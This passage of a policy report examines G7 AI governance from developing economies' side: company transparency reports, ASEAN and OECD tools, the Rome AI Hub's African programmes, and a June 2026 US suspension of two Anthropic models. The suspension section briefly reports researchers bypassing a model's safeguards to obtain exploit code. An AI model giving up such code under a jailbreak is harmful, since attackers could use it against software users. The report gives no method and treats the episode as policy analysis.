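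Roughly half of the 31 organisations had also reported in 2025. Nine of the 31 are French, seven Japanese, six American and four Canadian. The only two from developing economies are Infosys, from India, and MGOIT, from Romania. None is from Southeast Asia. Meta, xAI and DeepSeek are not among the 31 either. Meta and DeepSeek have released open-weight models, so a ministry that chooses an open-weight model to avoid depending on a foreign supplier may find no report on it.

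### What a regulator learns from one report

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, filed its first report, the *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), in April 2025. An official in Indonesia's health ministry who opened it to find out whether Claude is safe enough for a medical chatbot would find all 39 questions answered, but 33 of the answers are little more than references to other Anthropic pages, usually the company's Transparency Hub.

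| Section of the questionnaire | Questions | Answers that mainly refer elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying and evaluating risks | 8 | 7 |
| Managing risks and information security | 8 | 8 |
| Public documentation of AI systems | 5 | 4 |
| Governance and incidents | 8 | 5 |
| Marking AI-generated content | 2 | 1 |
| Research on safety and social risks | 4 | 4 |
| Wider benefits of AI | 4 | 4 |
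| Total | 39 | 33 |

The official would still find it useful to learn that Anthropic publishes a system card, a document on a model's tests and limitations, or an addendum to one, with each release. Anthropic also trains its staff on its safety policies and has signed an agreement with other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The report does not mention any arrangement for warning governments in the countries where people use Claude.

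The report contains no test results, so it has none for Indonesian or Javanese, and it doesn't describe how the model performs in any particular country. The safety gap between languages differs from model to model, so an official can't work it out from a company's general description.

Anthropic's use of links is defensible, because copying a long system card into a questionnaire would not help readers and a single page is easier to keep up to date than several. But the linked pages can change after the company files its report, so an official who opens the April 2025 report a year later may find different text there. This is one of Bogen and colleagues' criticisms of reports that depend on links.

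OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), filed the same day, has much fuller answers. Before launching GPT-4o, the company worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages. This is encouraging for an importing country, but the answer does not list the languages or report what the testers found in any of them, and refers the reader to the model's system card for details. The outside testing bodies OpenAI mentions in the answer are the US and UK AI safety institutes and two private organisations, METR (American) and Apollo (British).

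Both companies filed again in 2026. Even a full and honest report would give the Indonesian official only some of the information needed, because the questionnaire covers how a company manages risk in general, while the ministry wants to buy one product for one group of patients. The report is most useful for deciding which documents to request from the supplier.

### An outside assessment of the reports

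Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports published by late November 2025, surveyed 110 people, and interviewed staff of companies and civil society groups. They recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the answers don't represent the AI field as a whole, but their findings about the reports don't rely on the survey.

The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of specific models, and one wrote mainly about a model. This can make suppliers hard to compare, since one report may describe a company's ethics committee and another a particular chatbot. Most answers were "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described their safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores, and most did not clearly separate current practices from plans.

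Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questionnaire for this. Many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer truthfully in a sentence. They also noticed that some of the developers under the closest public scrutiny gave less detail than smaller firms because these developers relied on documents they had already published.

The OECD's analysis of the first round (2025) was more positive. It found many organisations developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, such as adversarial testing, with larger technology firms generally ahead. These findings are compatible with those of Bogen and colleagues, because the OECD was summarising companies' descriptions of themselves, which it had not verified, and a company can have good methods and still describe them vaguely.

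Google, Microsoft and Amazon give money to Brookings, and one member of the study team has since moved to Amazon Web Services. This is a reason to be more careful with the study's praise than with its criticism. For instance, Bogen and colleagues conclude that reporting helps companies clarify responsibilities and find gaps in their policies, but much of the evidence for this comes from the companies.

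The study came out in January 2026, early enough to influence version 2.0. It recommended separating developers from deployers, which the OECD also did. It also recommended asking for quantitative measures, having companies state which parts of a report outside auditors had checked, and opening the framework to every Friends Group country. The changes the OECD announced in May include none of these three, nor a question about results by language.

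### Southeast Asia and its own guide

Bogen and colleagues counted 13 Friends Group countries whose organisations could not file a report, seven of them in Southeast Asia: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam. Singapore was the only Southeast Asian member at the time whose organisations were eligible. A Thai company that built a health chatbot on an American model could not report on it, while a French company with a similar product could. Indonesia and Thailand have applied to join the OECD, and their organisations would become eligible once the countries became members.

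The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published its own voluntary guide on AI governance and ethics in 2024 and an expanded guide on generative AI in 2025. The expanded guide groups its recommendations under nine headings, including incident reporting, testing and assurance, security, and the origin of AI-generated content. Several of these overlap with actions in the Code of Conduct. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, count ASEAN among the regional bodies that are increasingly setting out their own approaches, while frameworks such as the OECD's AI Principles spread without most developing countries taking part in them.

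Singapore's media and technology regulator and Japan's communications ministry have offered to lead a mapping of the Code onto the Expanded ASEAN Guide. The mapping would identify which provisions match and which have no counterpart in the other document. According to the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, the work falls under ASEAN's Working Group on AI Governance, which Singapore chairs.

Mapping the ASEAN guide to the Code could save companies work, since those that follow the guide could see how much of the Code they already meet. Governments would be more interested in the guide's provisions that have no counterpart in the Code, because these could show gaps for the G7 to close. However, both documents are voluntary, so even a perfect match would not oblige developers to do anything. Singapore is also wealthy and has a capable regulator, so the gaps its officials notice may not be the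 ones that matter most in Laos.

The OECD has a separate project in the region, the AI Policy Toolkit, to help governments put the OECD's AI Principles into practice. Thailand's foreign ministry hosted a workshop on the toolkit on 6 August 2025 and planned a second "co-creation" workshop for 2026 with the OECD and the British and Japanese foreign ministries. Participants would test a prototype and contribute Southeast Asian views.

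Governments in the region can comment on the toolkit before the OECD finishes it, which they couldn't do with the Code. The stated purpose is to gather the region's input "to align with HAIP and the OECD AI Principles", so officials can influence how the toolkit explains the principles but apparently can't change them. In June 2026 the OECD presented the toolkit and the Reporting Framework together at a side event of its annual ministerial meeting. Combining them makes sense, because a ministry that learns to write AI policy also needs to know what it can and can't get from a company's report.

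Officials need practice to read company safety reports well. AI Safety Asia, a non-profit, works on this by training civil servants in the region. The number of people who complete a course is a poor measure of its effect. A better test would be to give trained and untrained officials the same published report, perhaps Anthropic's, and ask what else they would need to know before buying the product. If the trained group asked for test results in the local language, which version was tested and a contact for incidents, the course would have taught them something their ministries can use.

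### Voluntary reports or enforceable law

Supporters of voluntary reporting argue that it can spread quickly and adapt as the technology changes. The OECD (2026) says that comparable information builds trust and helps good practices spread. An article on the OECD's AI policy site compares the framework with internet coordination bodies such as ICANN, which manages domain names, and the IETF, which writes technical standards. These bodies began as voluntary arrangements and gradually became reference points for everyone.

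The comparison is limited because network operators must follow the internet's technical standards to exchange traffic with other networks, whereas developers can sell their models everywhere without answering the questionnaire. Meta and xAI have not reported and have suffered no obvious loss.

A better argument for voluntary reports, from an importing country's point of view, is that preparing them may improve how companies manage safety. According to the *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, participating companies reported several internal benefits. If filling in the form leads a company to notice that nobody is responsible for handling incidents, and to appoint someone, users in Cambodia benefit even if no Cambodian official reads the report. It is difficult to know how often this happens, because the only evidence comes from the companies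 themselves.

CAIDP also welcomed the first reports as "a meaningful step toward greater public accountability" and belongs to the Partners' Community, but it thinks the G7 needs to go further. Besides its call for enforceable law, CAIDP urged G7 leaders in June 2025 to ratify the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It also asked for bans on AI that violates human rights, a duty to shut down systems that escape human control, and standards of transparency and human oversight for every system that affects people's rights. It wanted people to be able to contest those systems' decisions about them.

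The published reports support CAIDP's case. After more than a year of voluntary reporting, companies still choose how much to disclose, and nobody checks what they write. A G7 law that required developers to publish safety results would also help countries outside the G7, since anyone can read a public document. But legislators in Washington or Paris would write it for their own voters. Even a strict law might not require testing in Khmer or Vietnamese, and a patient in Phnom Penh would have no right to use it in court.

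Governments in Southeast Asia can use safety reports when buying AI systems without waiting for such a law. Bogen and colleagues suggest that Friends Group governments could count a good report in a company's favour. A ministry could go further and make a report a condition of the contract, with extra questions about results in the country's languages and a duty to report incidents. The answers would then be contractual promises, and a supplier that gave false ones could be liable. Most of these countries are too small to insist on this alone, but if several ASEAN governments used the same extra questions, a developer could answer them once for the whole region. The officials working on the Singapore–Japan mapping would be well placed to draft these questions.

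## The G7's AI Hub for Sustainable Development and aid to Africa

The AI Hub for Sustainable Development, which Italy runs with the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), is the G7's main AI programme for developing economies. It works in Africa, mostly with companies, and gives start-ups computing power, advice and introductions to European firms. It offers little direct help to a health ministry that wants to check a Swahili chatbot, although it could support such work at small cost.

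### From an Italian proposal to an office in Rome

Italy proposed the Hub during its G7 presidency in 2024, and the G7 leaders backed the idea at their summit that June, according to Digital Watch's *G7 summit underscores ethical AI, digital inclusion, and global solidarity*. OECD's *AI Hub for Sustainable Development* (2025) summarizes their broad aims for the Hub, which would form partnerships to support local AI ecosystems, strengthen capacities to use AI for sustainable development, and complement what donors already do.

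The Hub opened in Rome on 20 June 2025. Italy's Ministry of Enterprises and Made in Italy, which handles industrial policy, leads it with UNDP, which does the day-to-day work. The director, Keyzom Ngodup Massally, also heads UNDP's digital and AI programmes. UNDP's launch announcement, *G7-Endorsed AI Hub for Sustainable Development Launches in Rome* (2025), names Egypt, Kenya, Côte d'Ivoire and the African Development Bank as leading collaborators, but describes no board on which African governments have a vote.

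The Hub is part of the Mattei Plan, Italy's programme of investment and cooperation with African countries. According to the Italian Embassy in Nairobi, Italy's industry minister, Adolfo Urso, says the Hub contributes to development through "the private sector and market-driven projects". This view is to be expected from an industry ministry, and it helps explain why the Hub works much more with start-ups than with regulators.

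The Hub's partner countries at launch were Algeria, Angola, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Mauritania, Morocco, Mozambique, the Republic of Congo, Senegal, Tanzania and Tunisia. The Democratic Republic of Congo, Gabon, Rwanda and Zambia have since joined, bringing the total to 18. The Hub therefore includes more African countries than the Hiroshima Friends Group. Kenya, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo are all partners, so the Hub could share the results of one health ministry's Swahili test with the other two.

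UNDP gave no budget at the launch. It said that an arrangement with the European Commission and an agreement between the Italian ministry and Microsoft would "commit significant resources", but did not say how much. The only published figure for the Hub's own spending is the embassy's "USD 3M+ Compute Cells", which probably means credits for computing time. A report the Hub released at its launch put the shortfall in African investment in computing power at $30 billion, about ten thousand times that amount.

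### What the Hub has delivered

The Hub's best-documented result is the Compute Accelerator, a programme that ran from October 2025 to March 2026. It offered computing credits, mentoring and international contacts to 20 companies with a tested product and 100 younger ones, according to the UN Innovation Network's *AI Hub Compute Accelerator Programme Application* (2025). By December 2025 the Hub had filled all 120 places and also had ten builders of AI infrastructure, according to Africa Solutions Media Hub (2025).

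The embassy also reports that 1.5 million GPU hours were "deployed", which could mean that start-ups used them or only that the Hub allocated them. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that runs most AI models, and about 170 of them running nonstop for a year would supply 1.5 million hours. That is enough for a number of start-ups to adapt an existing model to a local language and offer it to users, but far too little to train a frontier model.

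Its other figures are weaker. "1000+ Innovators Engaged" could include anyone who attended an event. The 25 partnerships listed match the number UNDP announced on the day the Hub opened, so the figure probably counts those same agreements rather than their results.

In June 2026, African AI companies signed seven partnerships with Italian and European firms in Bologna, according to Whitehead's *Seven African-European AI Partnerships Signed in Bologna Under G7-Endorsed AI Hub* (2026), but signing an agreement is still an early step. Adnkronos's *Undp Italia e Centro Studi Americani ospitano delegazione bipartisan* (2026), an account of a meeting with US congressional staff, provides slightly better evidence. Three start-ups in the Hub's portfolio, Crane AI Labs from East Africa, DeepLeaf from Morocco and Horus Labs from Rwanda, were among the firms that showed products already in use in health,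 farming and digital infrastructure. The account comes from a press release by the hosts and doesn't explain how much the Hub contributed to the products.

The table compares what the organisers announced with what they report having done. The last column shows which of an importing government's tasks each activity would help with.

| Activity | Announced | Reported as done | Tasks it helps with |
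|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Accelerator | Credits and mentoring for 120 companies | Places filled; 1.5 million GPU hours "deployed" | None directly |
| AI Infrastructure Builder | Links between builders, governments and lenders | Ten builders taken on by December 2025 | Buying and deploying |
| Green Compute Coalition | Report on Africa's computing shortfall | Report released in June 2025 | None directly |
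| AI Hub Platform | Website with a chatbot that guides innovators | Presented in June 2025 | None directly |
| Business partnerships | 25 in June 2025, seven in June 2026 | Agreements announced or signed | Buying and deploying |
| Cyber4Africa | Security checks, training and advice for AI start-ups | Launched in May 2026 | Testing and incidents, for security only |
| AI 10 Billion, with the African Development Bank | Up to $10 billion by 2035 | Planning talks in October 2026 | Buying and deploying |

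Of the Hub's seven activities, only Cyber4Africa is mainly about safety. The other six concern computing power, contacts for start-ups, or investment. Cyber4Africa uses Cisco's training facility in Nairobi. It should help a start-up keep attackers out of its systems, which matters a great deal if the start-up holds health records, but it won't show whether the start-up's chatbot gives dangerous advice in Swahili. A reasonable guess is that safety gets less than a tenth of the Hub's money, since the one published sum is for computing.

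Safety has become more prominent among the Hub's aims. *AI Hub for Sustainable Development*, a 2024 report on its design, organised the Hub's work around data, computing power and talent. The embassy now lists those three pillars plus trust and financing. Cyber4Africa is the only programme on the embassy's list that clearly belongs under trust.

### Where UNDP's figures come from

Three of the four promises that UNDP made in the Friends Group's Action Plan concern infrastructure, national strategies and investment, and the figure in each has a different kind of basis. The first is to help 14 governments with African infrastructure by arranging access to computing power and technical training. The Hub opened with 14 partner countries, which is almost certainly where the figure comes from. It now has 18, so either the Action Plan used an old number or four newer partners will have to wait.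 UNDP doesn't define what counts as help, and the Hub's published results are mostly about companies.

The second promise is to help more than 20 countries with "AI readiness and strategy". This worldwide figure comes from UNDP's country offices rather than from the Hub. UNDP slides describe how its AI Sprint programme invited offices in every region to say where they wanted help, for instance with drafting a national strategy. UNDP's *Seeing Around the Bend* (2026) reports that the Sprint covered more than 60 projects in over 40 countries by July 2026. UNDP also completed 26 AI Landscape Assessments, its reviews of how ready a country is for AI, between 2024 and 2026, according to Black Engineer. The target is therefore realistic, and UNDP may well have passed it already. But UNDP hasn't named the 20 countries, so outsiders can't tell which projects count towards the target.

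The third figure, $10 billion, is a fundraising goal. The African Development Bank and UNDP launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative at a forum in Nairobi in February 2026. They hoped to mobilise "up to" that amount and create 40 million jobs by 2035, according to eTrade for all's *African Development Bank, UNDP and partners launch the AI 10 Billion Initiative* (2026). In the Action Plan a month later, UNDP dropped "up to" and wrote that it "will mobilise" the money.

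By October, UNDP and the bank had changed some of the numbers. UNDP's (2026) account of talks in Abidjan describes $1 billion a year over the next decade and a contribution to 25 million jobs, without explaining the lower figure. The talks were meant to move the initiative "from launch to delivery", starting in five countries and reaching twenty by the end of 2027. The two organisations were still inviting governments, development lenders, private investors and charities to join, so the $10 billion is money they hope others will invest.

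UNDP also links the initiative to a $1 trillion gain in Africa's GDP. That figure comes from a 2025 African Development Bank report, which projects what widespread and inclusive use of AI could add to the continent's economy by 2035, regardless of who funds it. If the gain occurs, it will be hard to tell how much of it the initiative caused.

The initiative would also create more systems that need checking. UNDP expects the products to include voice services that advise farmers in their own languages, credit tools for market traders, and software that supports clinical decisions in local health centres. The work in each country has three stages: finding opportunities to raise productivity, preparing projects for investors, and bringing the investors together. In describing these stages, UNDP does not mention testing the clinical software before nurses use it. Adding a test to the second stage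 would take little extra work, because lenders already examine a project's finances before funding it.

### Safety work in UNDP's country programmes

UNDP does more on governance and safety outside the Hub. Its country work covers several of the six tasks, at least in part.

It helped Mauritius consult the public and industry on a national AI strategy. It also helped Ghana and Zimbabwe with strategy and gave their officials practical training. It drew up a plan for a regulatory sandbox in Ecuador, which lets companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. Its work in Trinidad and Tobago pointed to public purchasing as a practical way to influence which AI systems come into use. It found that institutions in Rwanda needed clearer arrangements for deciding who acts when an AI system causes a problem. Its assessment of Malawi included safe testing among the foundations the country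 needs.

Most of these examples identify a need. For example, UNDP reports that Rwanda lacks clear coordination on AI risk, but does not report that Rwanda has since established it. UNDP criticises most AI training for governments as shallow, and rightly aims to train officials "who can interrogate AI systems" as well as raise awareness. Officials who can question a supplier's claims have roughly the skills a health ministry needs to read documentation and test systems locally. UNDP would make a strong case for its programme if it published how many officials can now do this and how it checked.

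UNDP also promised in the Action Plan to share safety tools from 17 organisations through its AI Trust and Safety Re-imagination Programme, which it started in early 2025. UNDP didn't list the tools. If one of them is a method for testing chatbots in African languages, it may be more useful to a ministry than anything in the Hub's own programme.

Other recent UNDP projects follow the Hub's pattern. In October 2026, UNDP agreed with the GSMA, the mobile operators' global trade body, to give African pilot projects better access to computing power. iAfrica's *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI* notes that the two organisations published no budget, number of pilots, amount of computing or timetable. In December, UNDP brought young people from South Africa, Rwanda, Malawi, Zambia and Togo to Johannesburg for a five-day workshop on building AI products (Whitehead, *UNDP Brings Young AI Innovators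 From Five Countries to Johannesburg*, 2026).

### What the G7 has promised developing countries

The Hub is the most concrete part of a longer series of G7 promises. At a March 2024 meeting in Italy, G7 technology ministers said they would continue a dialogue with developing countries about common challenges, supported by UNDP and the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU). They did not mention AI in that commitment. They also acknowledged the importance of building AI capacity that reflects local cultures and languages, which is closer to what Swahili speakers need than most of what followed.

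The G7 leaders made their fullest promise on AI at their June 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada. In their statement on AI for prosperity, they said they had heard developing countries' concerns about "disruption and exclusion" (G7, 2025). They committed to "bridge gaps in AI infrastructure and capacity", invest in locally led innovation, and share knowledge and access to AI with local universities "on mutually agreed terms". They would do this through existing programmes, including the Hub and the Hiroshima Friends Group.

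The leaders committed no money to any of this. They described the AI they would share as "trusted and secure" but did not offer to help partner countries test it, read developers' documents or respond to incidents. The statement's practical help with trust is a toolkit for organisations that deploy AI, which is part of a plan for small and medium-sized businesses in the G7's own economies. The G7 could also give the toolkit to a hospital in Dakar if someone translated and adapted it.

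A year later, in Évian, France, the G7 leaders adopted the *Leaders' Declaration on Mutually Beneficial International Partnerships* (2026), which covers partnerships with developing countries but never mentions AI. The closest it comes is a promise to promote "resilient transportation, energy and digital infrastructures". It names the Mattei Plan among several initiatives the leaders "note", but not the Hub. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto counted 33 commitments in the declaration, mostly on tax, debt, private investment and supply chains.

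The G7 leaders did discuss the risks of frontier models in Évian, in a separate statement on the world economy, the *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). They asked their finance ministers and central bankers to examine how AI could affect the financial sector, and the G7's group of cyber experts to share more information. Egypt and Kenya supported the statement as partner countries, but it gives them no part in this work. Kenyan banks face the same attackers as Canadian ones, so a Kenyan regulator would gain from the experts' warnings.

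The digital ministers were more positive about the Hub when they met in May 2026. They credited it with closer partnerships in Africa that speed up the use of AI, add computing power and help start-ups grow, in line with the activities listed above. Across these texts, the G7 treats the dangers of advanced AI mainly as a matter for its members and offers developing countries help with using AI.

### What African governments have asked for

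In July 2024 the African Union, which includes every African state, endorsed a Continental AI Strategy with five broad aims: gaining the benefits of AI, building the ability to develop and use it, minimising its risks, attracting investment, and cooperating within Africa and with other regions. UNDP describes the Hub's work as following this strategy closely. That is fair for building ability and attracting investment, but the Hub has done little to minimise risks beyond Cyber4Africa.

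Local languages are another priority. According to iAfrica, the digital ministries of Benin, Kenya, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo have backed a GSMA project that is building trial language models for Amharic, Malagasy, isiZulu, Pulaar and Swahili. The project could matter for safety as well as for use, because safeguards often work less well in languages with little digital text. The Hub could help by giving computing time to the project or to the universities that would test its models.

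African officials and experts also want more influence over AI rules. France's development agency, AFD, reports that participants in a March 2026 workshop called for closer regional cooperation to pool scarce expertise. It also cites a report by Lawyers Hub, a Kenyan organisation, which argues that African countries should take a full part in shaping international AI standards, with money from development lenders. Neither the Hub's programmes nor the Évian declaration provides for this. Helping to shape standards is the last of the six tasks. With 18 partner countries, the Hub would be a convenient place for African officials to agree a common position before an OECD or UN meeting.

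### Do infrastructure and skills have to come first?

One argument for starting with infrastructure and skills is that safety work depends on both. A government can't test a model without engineers, and it can't run its own copy of an open-weight model without computing hardware. The skills people gain by building an application also carry over to testing one, as with the World Bank's planned academy. UNDP's assistant administrator Marcos Neto made a similar argument at the Hub's launch, saying it was strengthening "the essential foundations of AI development" instead of offering training on existing tools.

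*Financing the AI Triad* (2026), a University of Oxford report, supports a similar order for financing AI. In the first stage, governments fund national data centres, research capacity and initial access to computing power through loans and grants, because these earn little at the start. The second stage produces better data and working prototypes. Private investors are unlikely to pay for the first stage in most African countries. In 2023, AI companies in the United States received $67.2 billion in investment, compared with $15 million in Kenya and $2.9 million in Nigeria, according to UNDP figures reported in *Black Engineer*.

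However, AI systems arrive before the foundations are in place. UNDP's own work with governments shows AI coming in through software packages, purchasing decisions and everyday use before the means to "coordinate, govern, evaluate and sustain it" exist. The report based on its 26 country assessments concludes that the main risk is unmanaged adoption, not too little adoption. If that is right, a programme that speeds up adoption and leaves evaluation for later increases the main risk, at least for a few years.

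Both sides are right about skills, but the argument for putting infrastructure first is much weaker. The WhatsApp tests by Mittal and colleagues needed local experts but no data centre in Kenya, and the same is true of testing any chatbot that runs on its supplier's servers. The ministry needs computing power when it wants to run an open-weight model itself, but a test takes a tiny part of what the Hub already provides. One per cent of the Hub's 1.5 million GPU hours would keep two GPUs busy for about ten months, enough to put many thousands of test questions to a mid-sized model.

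The Hub's training and advice go mainly to start-up founders and engineers, who have good reasons to make their products work but fewer reasons to publish the failures. The ministry's own staff also need the skills to test those products independently. If the Compute Accelerator reserved a few of its 120 places for university or government testing teams, it would support both product development and independent testing, without waiting for a proposed African safety institute or a UN fund.

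Another reason to build computing power in Africa is control. The Accelerator, whose launch partners included Amazon Web Services and Cineca, an Italian supercomputing centre, offers credits for cloud services, which run on machines that others own. The credits let a Kenyan start-up build a product sooner, but they don't protect the product if the owner of the machines or the model withdraws access, whether by choice or on its government's orders.

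## The June 2026 suspension of American models and the "trusted partners" plan

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department to keep foreigners from using its two newest models. The company switched both off for every customer in the world.

The models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, had been out for three days. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong protections against misuse in cyber attacks. Mythos has fewer protections, and only selected organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing could use it, to find and fix weaknesses in software.

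### Who shut the models down

Accounts of the order differ. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, writes that the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend the models. The letter itself was narrower. According to Bloomberg, which saw a copy and whose report appears in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving access to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), sent to Lutnick six days later, also describes a licence requirement.

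Anthropic had no licence, so in practice the order was a ban on foreign use. It did not require the company to cut off Americans. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it did so because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. A hospital in Nairobi would have lost access either way. But if companies learn to check nationality, a similar order would cut off only foreign users, and fewer Americans would have a reason to object.

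Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. He acted after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tested other models and found that weaker ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same flaws and write the same code. Anthropic wanted its products back on sale, so its tests aren't neutral evidence, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter.

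The legal basis was also new. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had long advised companies that using software remotely, without receiving its code, is not an export. Under Lutnick's interpretation, a clinic in Kampala receives an American export when it types a question into Fable. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the department, later told a House committee that there had been no review by other agencies and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026).

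### Nineteen days without Fable

Access came back in stages.

| Dates in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Customers worldwide | Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | US organisations on a government list |
| From 1 July | Customers worldwide | The listed US organisations, with other partners to follow |

On 26 June Lutnick exempted the listed organisations and their foreign employees from the licence rule for Mythos. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. The department can still revoke access when it sees fit.

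Anthropic made several concessions. It trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised US agencies early access to new models, quick notice of serious safeguard failures, and computing power for government testing. All the commitments it listed are to the US government, so a Kenyan regulator would learn of a failure only if Anthropic or an American agency chose to report it.

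Fable was also slightly different when it returned. The new filter stops more harmless coding requests than the old one and sends them to an older model, Opus 4.8, so anyone who had tested Fable on 11 June would need to repeat at least some of the tests in July.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI was affected. It limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

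### The summit at Évian

The G7 leaders met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while both models were still offline. At the opening dinner, delegates talked to Lutnick about letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use the most advanced American models despite the ban. Diplomats told Reuters that the partners could be countries or companies (*G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, The Straits Times).

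The phrase "trusted partners" was already in use in Washington. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order that invites developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order also lets the government choose "trusted partners" to receive early access, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026).

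On 17 June, the leaders had lunch with about a dozen heads of AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, said afterwards that the suspension "wasn't addressed head-on", according to Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026).

French President Emmanuel Macron was the most critical leader in public. He thought it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called their response "strictly nationalist", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). He also argued that nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment (Japan Today, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). He proposed instead a platform where "a number of democracies" would set common standards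 and share information about cyber risks. Ministers were to finish the details in September (Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*).

Macron did not define which countries count as democracies. Laos and Viet Nam belong to the Hiroshima Friends Group and are one-party states, so they would presumably be left out.

*Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei and Hassabis proposed a coalition led by the United States, and that Canada, under Prime Minister Mark Carney, supported the idea. Trump called the lunch "a great meeting" and said the talks with Anthropic were "going fine". German Chancellor Friedrich Merz wanted Europe to work with Washington to keep the benefits of AI accessible to all countries, but he did not name any poorer countries. The leaders' development declaration left out AI. They also issued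 no joint declaration on AI access, according to DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026).

Brazil, Egypt, India and Kenya were the developing economies invited as partner countries, alongside South Korea. Macron said that partner leaders took part in the AI session, but he described only the contribution of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, who confirmed that India would join measures to protect children online. The Associated Press, Reuters, dpa and Politico reports do not quote any of the four on access to models. Journalists mostly interviewed Europeans and company heads, so the four may well have raised the issue in private.

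The United Arab Emirates was more open about what it wanted. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) quotes Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, as saying in July that partners should help design the controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed". The IMF classes the Emirates as a developing economy, but the country is rich and has far more influence in Washington than Kenya or Laos.

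### What became of the plan

Lutnick's withdrawal of the controls removed the immediate need for an exemption, and the G7 has not announced criteria for trusted partners or a list of countries. By August the administration had a voluntary framework for reviewing closed models, meaning those whose weights the developer keeps, but the White House did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The remaining American arrangements are therefore hard for outsiders to judge, and a government that wants to qualify can't read the conditions.

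No developing economy is known to have qualified at the national level. Individual organisations may have a better chance, since Anthropic planned to add 150 of them in more than 15 countries to Glasswing. These could include a Brazilian bank or an Indian software company, but Anthropic had not publicly named the countries. Even the European Union was still negotiating for access to Mythos in early July.

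At ministerial meetings in September and October, France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, proposed a more lasting arrangement, a high-level G7 group that would test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. According to UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), she told the French Senate that the United States had declined to join a statement with the other six countries and had asked them to wait for its own assessment. A White House official called the proposal vague and said the administration feared needless bureaucracy.

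The second meeting, held online on 20 October, produced a chair's statement, which France could issue without the other members' approval and which presented the high-level group only as an option, according to 春夏冬 [Akinai] (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明*. Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* made the result sound firmer than it was by reporting that the ministers had agreed to strengthen cooperation. France planned to return to the subject in December.

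Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made a similar suggestion in September, when he said AI needed a body like the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, described a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. The Financial Stability Board would be a reasonable model for importing countries, because its members include Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa as well as the G7.

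Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and nobody has explained how the promises will be enforced.

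Bahrain is the only signatory in the IMF's group of developing economies, and it is a wealthy one. But the declaration is open to new signatories, so Kenya or Indonesia could join and ask for the warnings to go to every signatory. This would probably do more for their safety than waiting for a place on an American list.

### What a regulator loses without access

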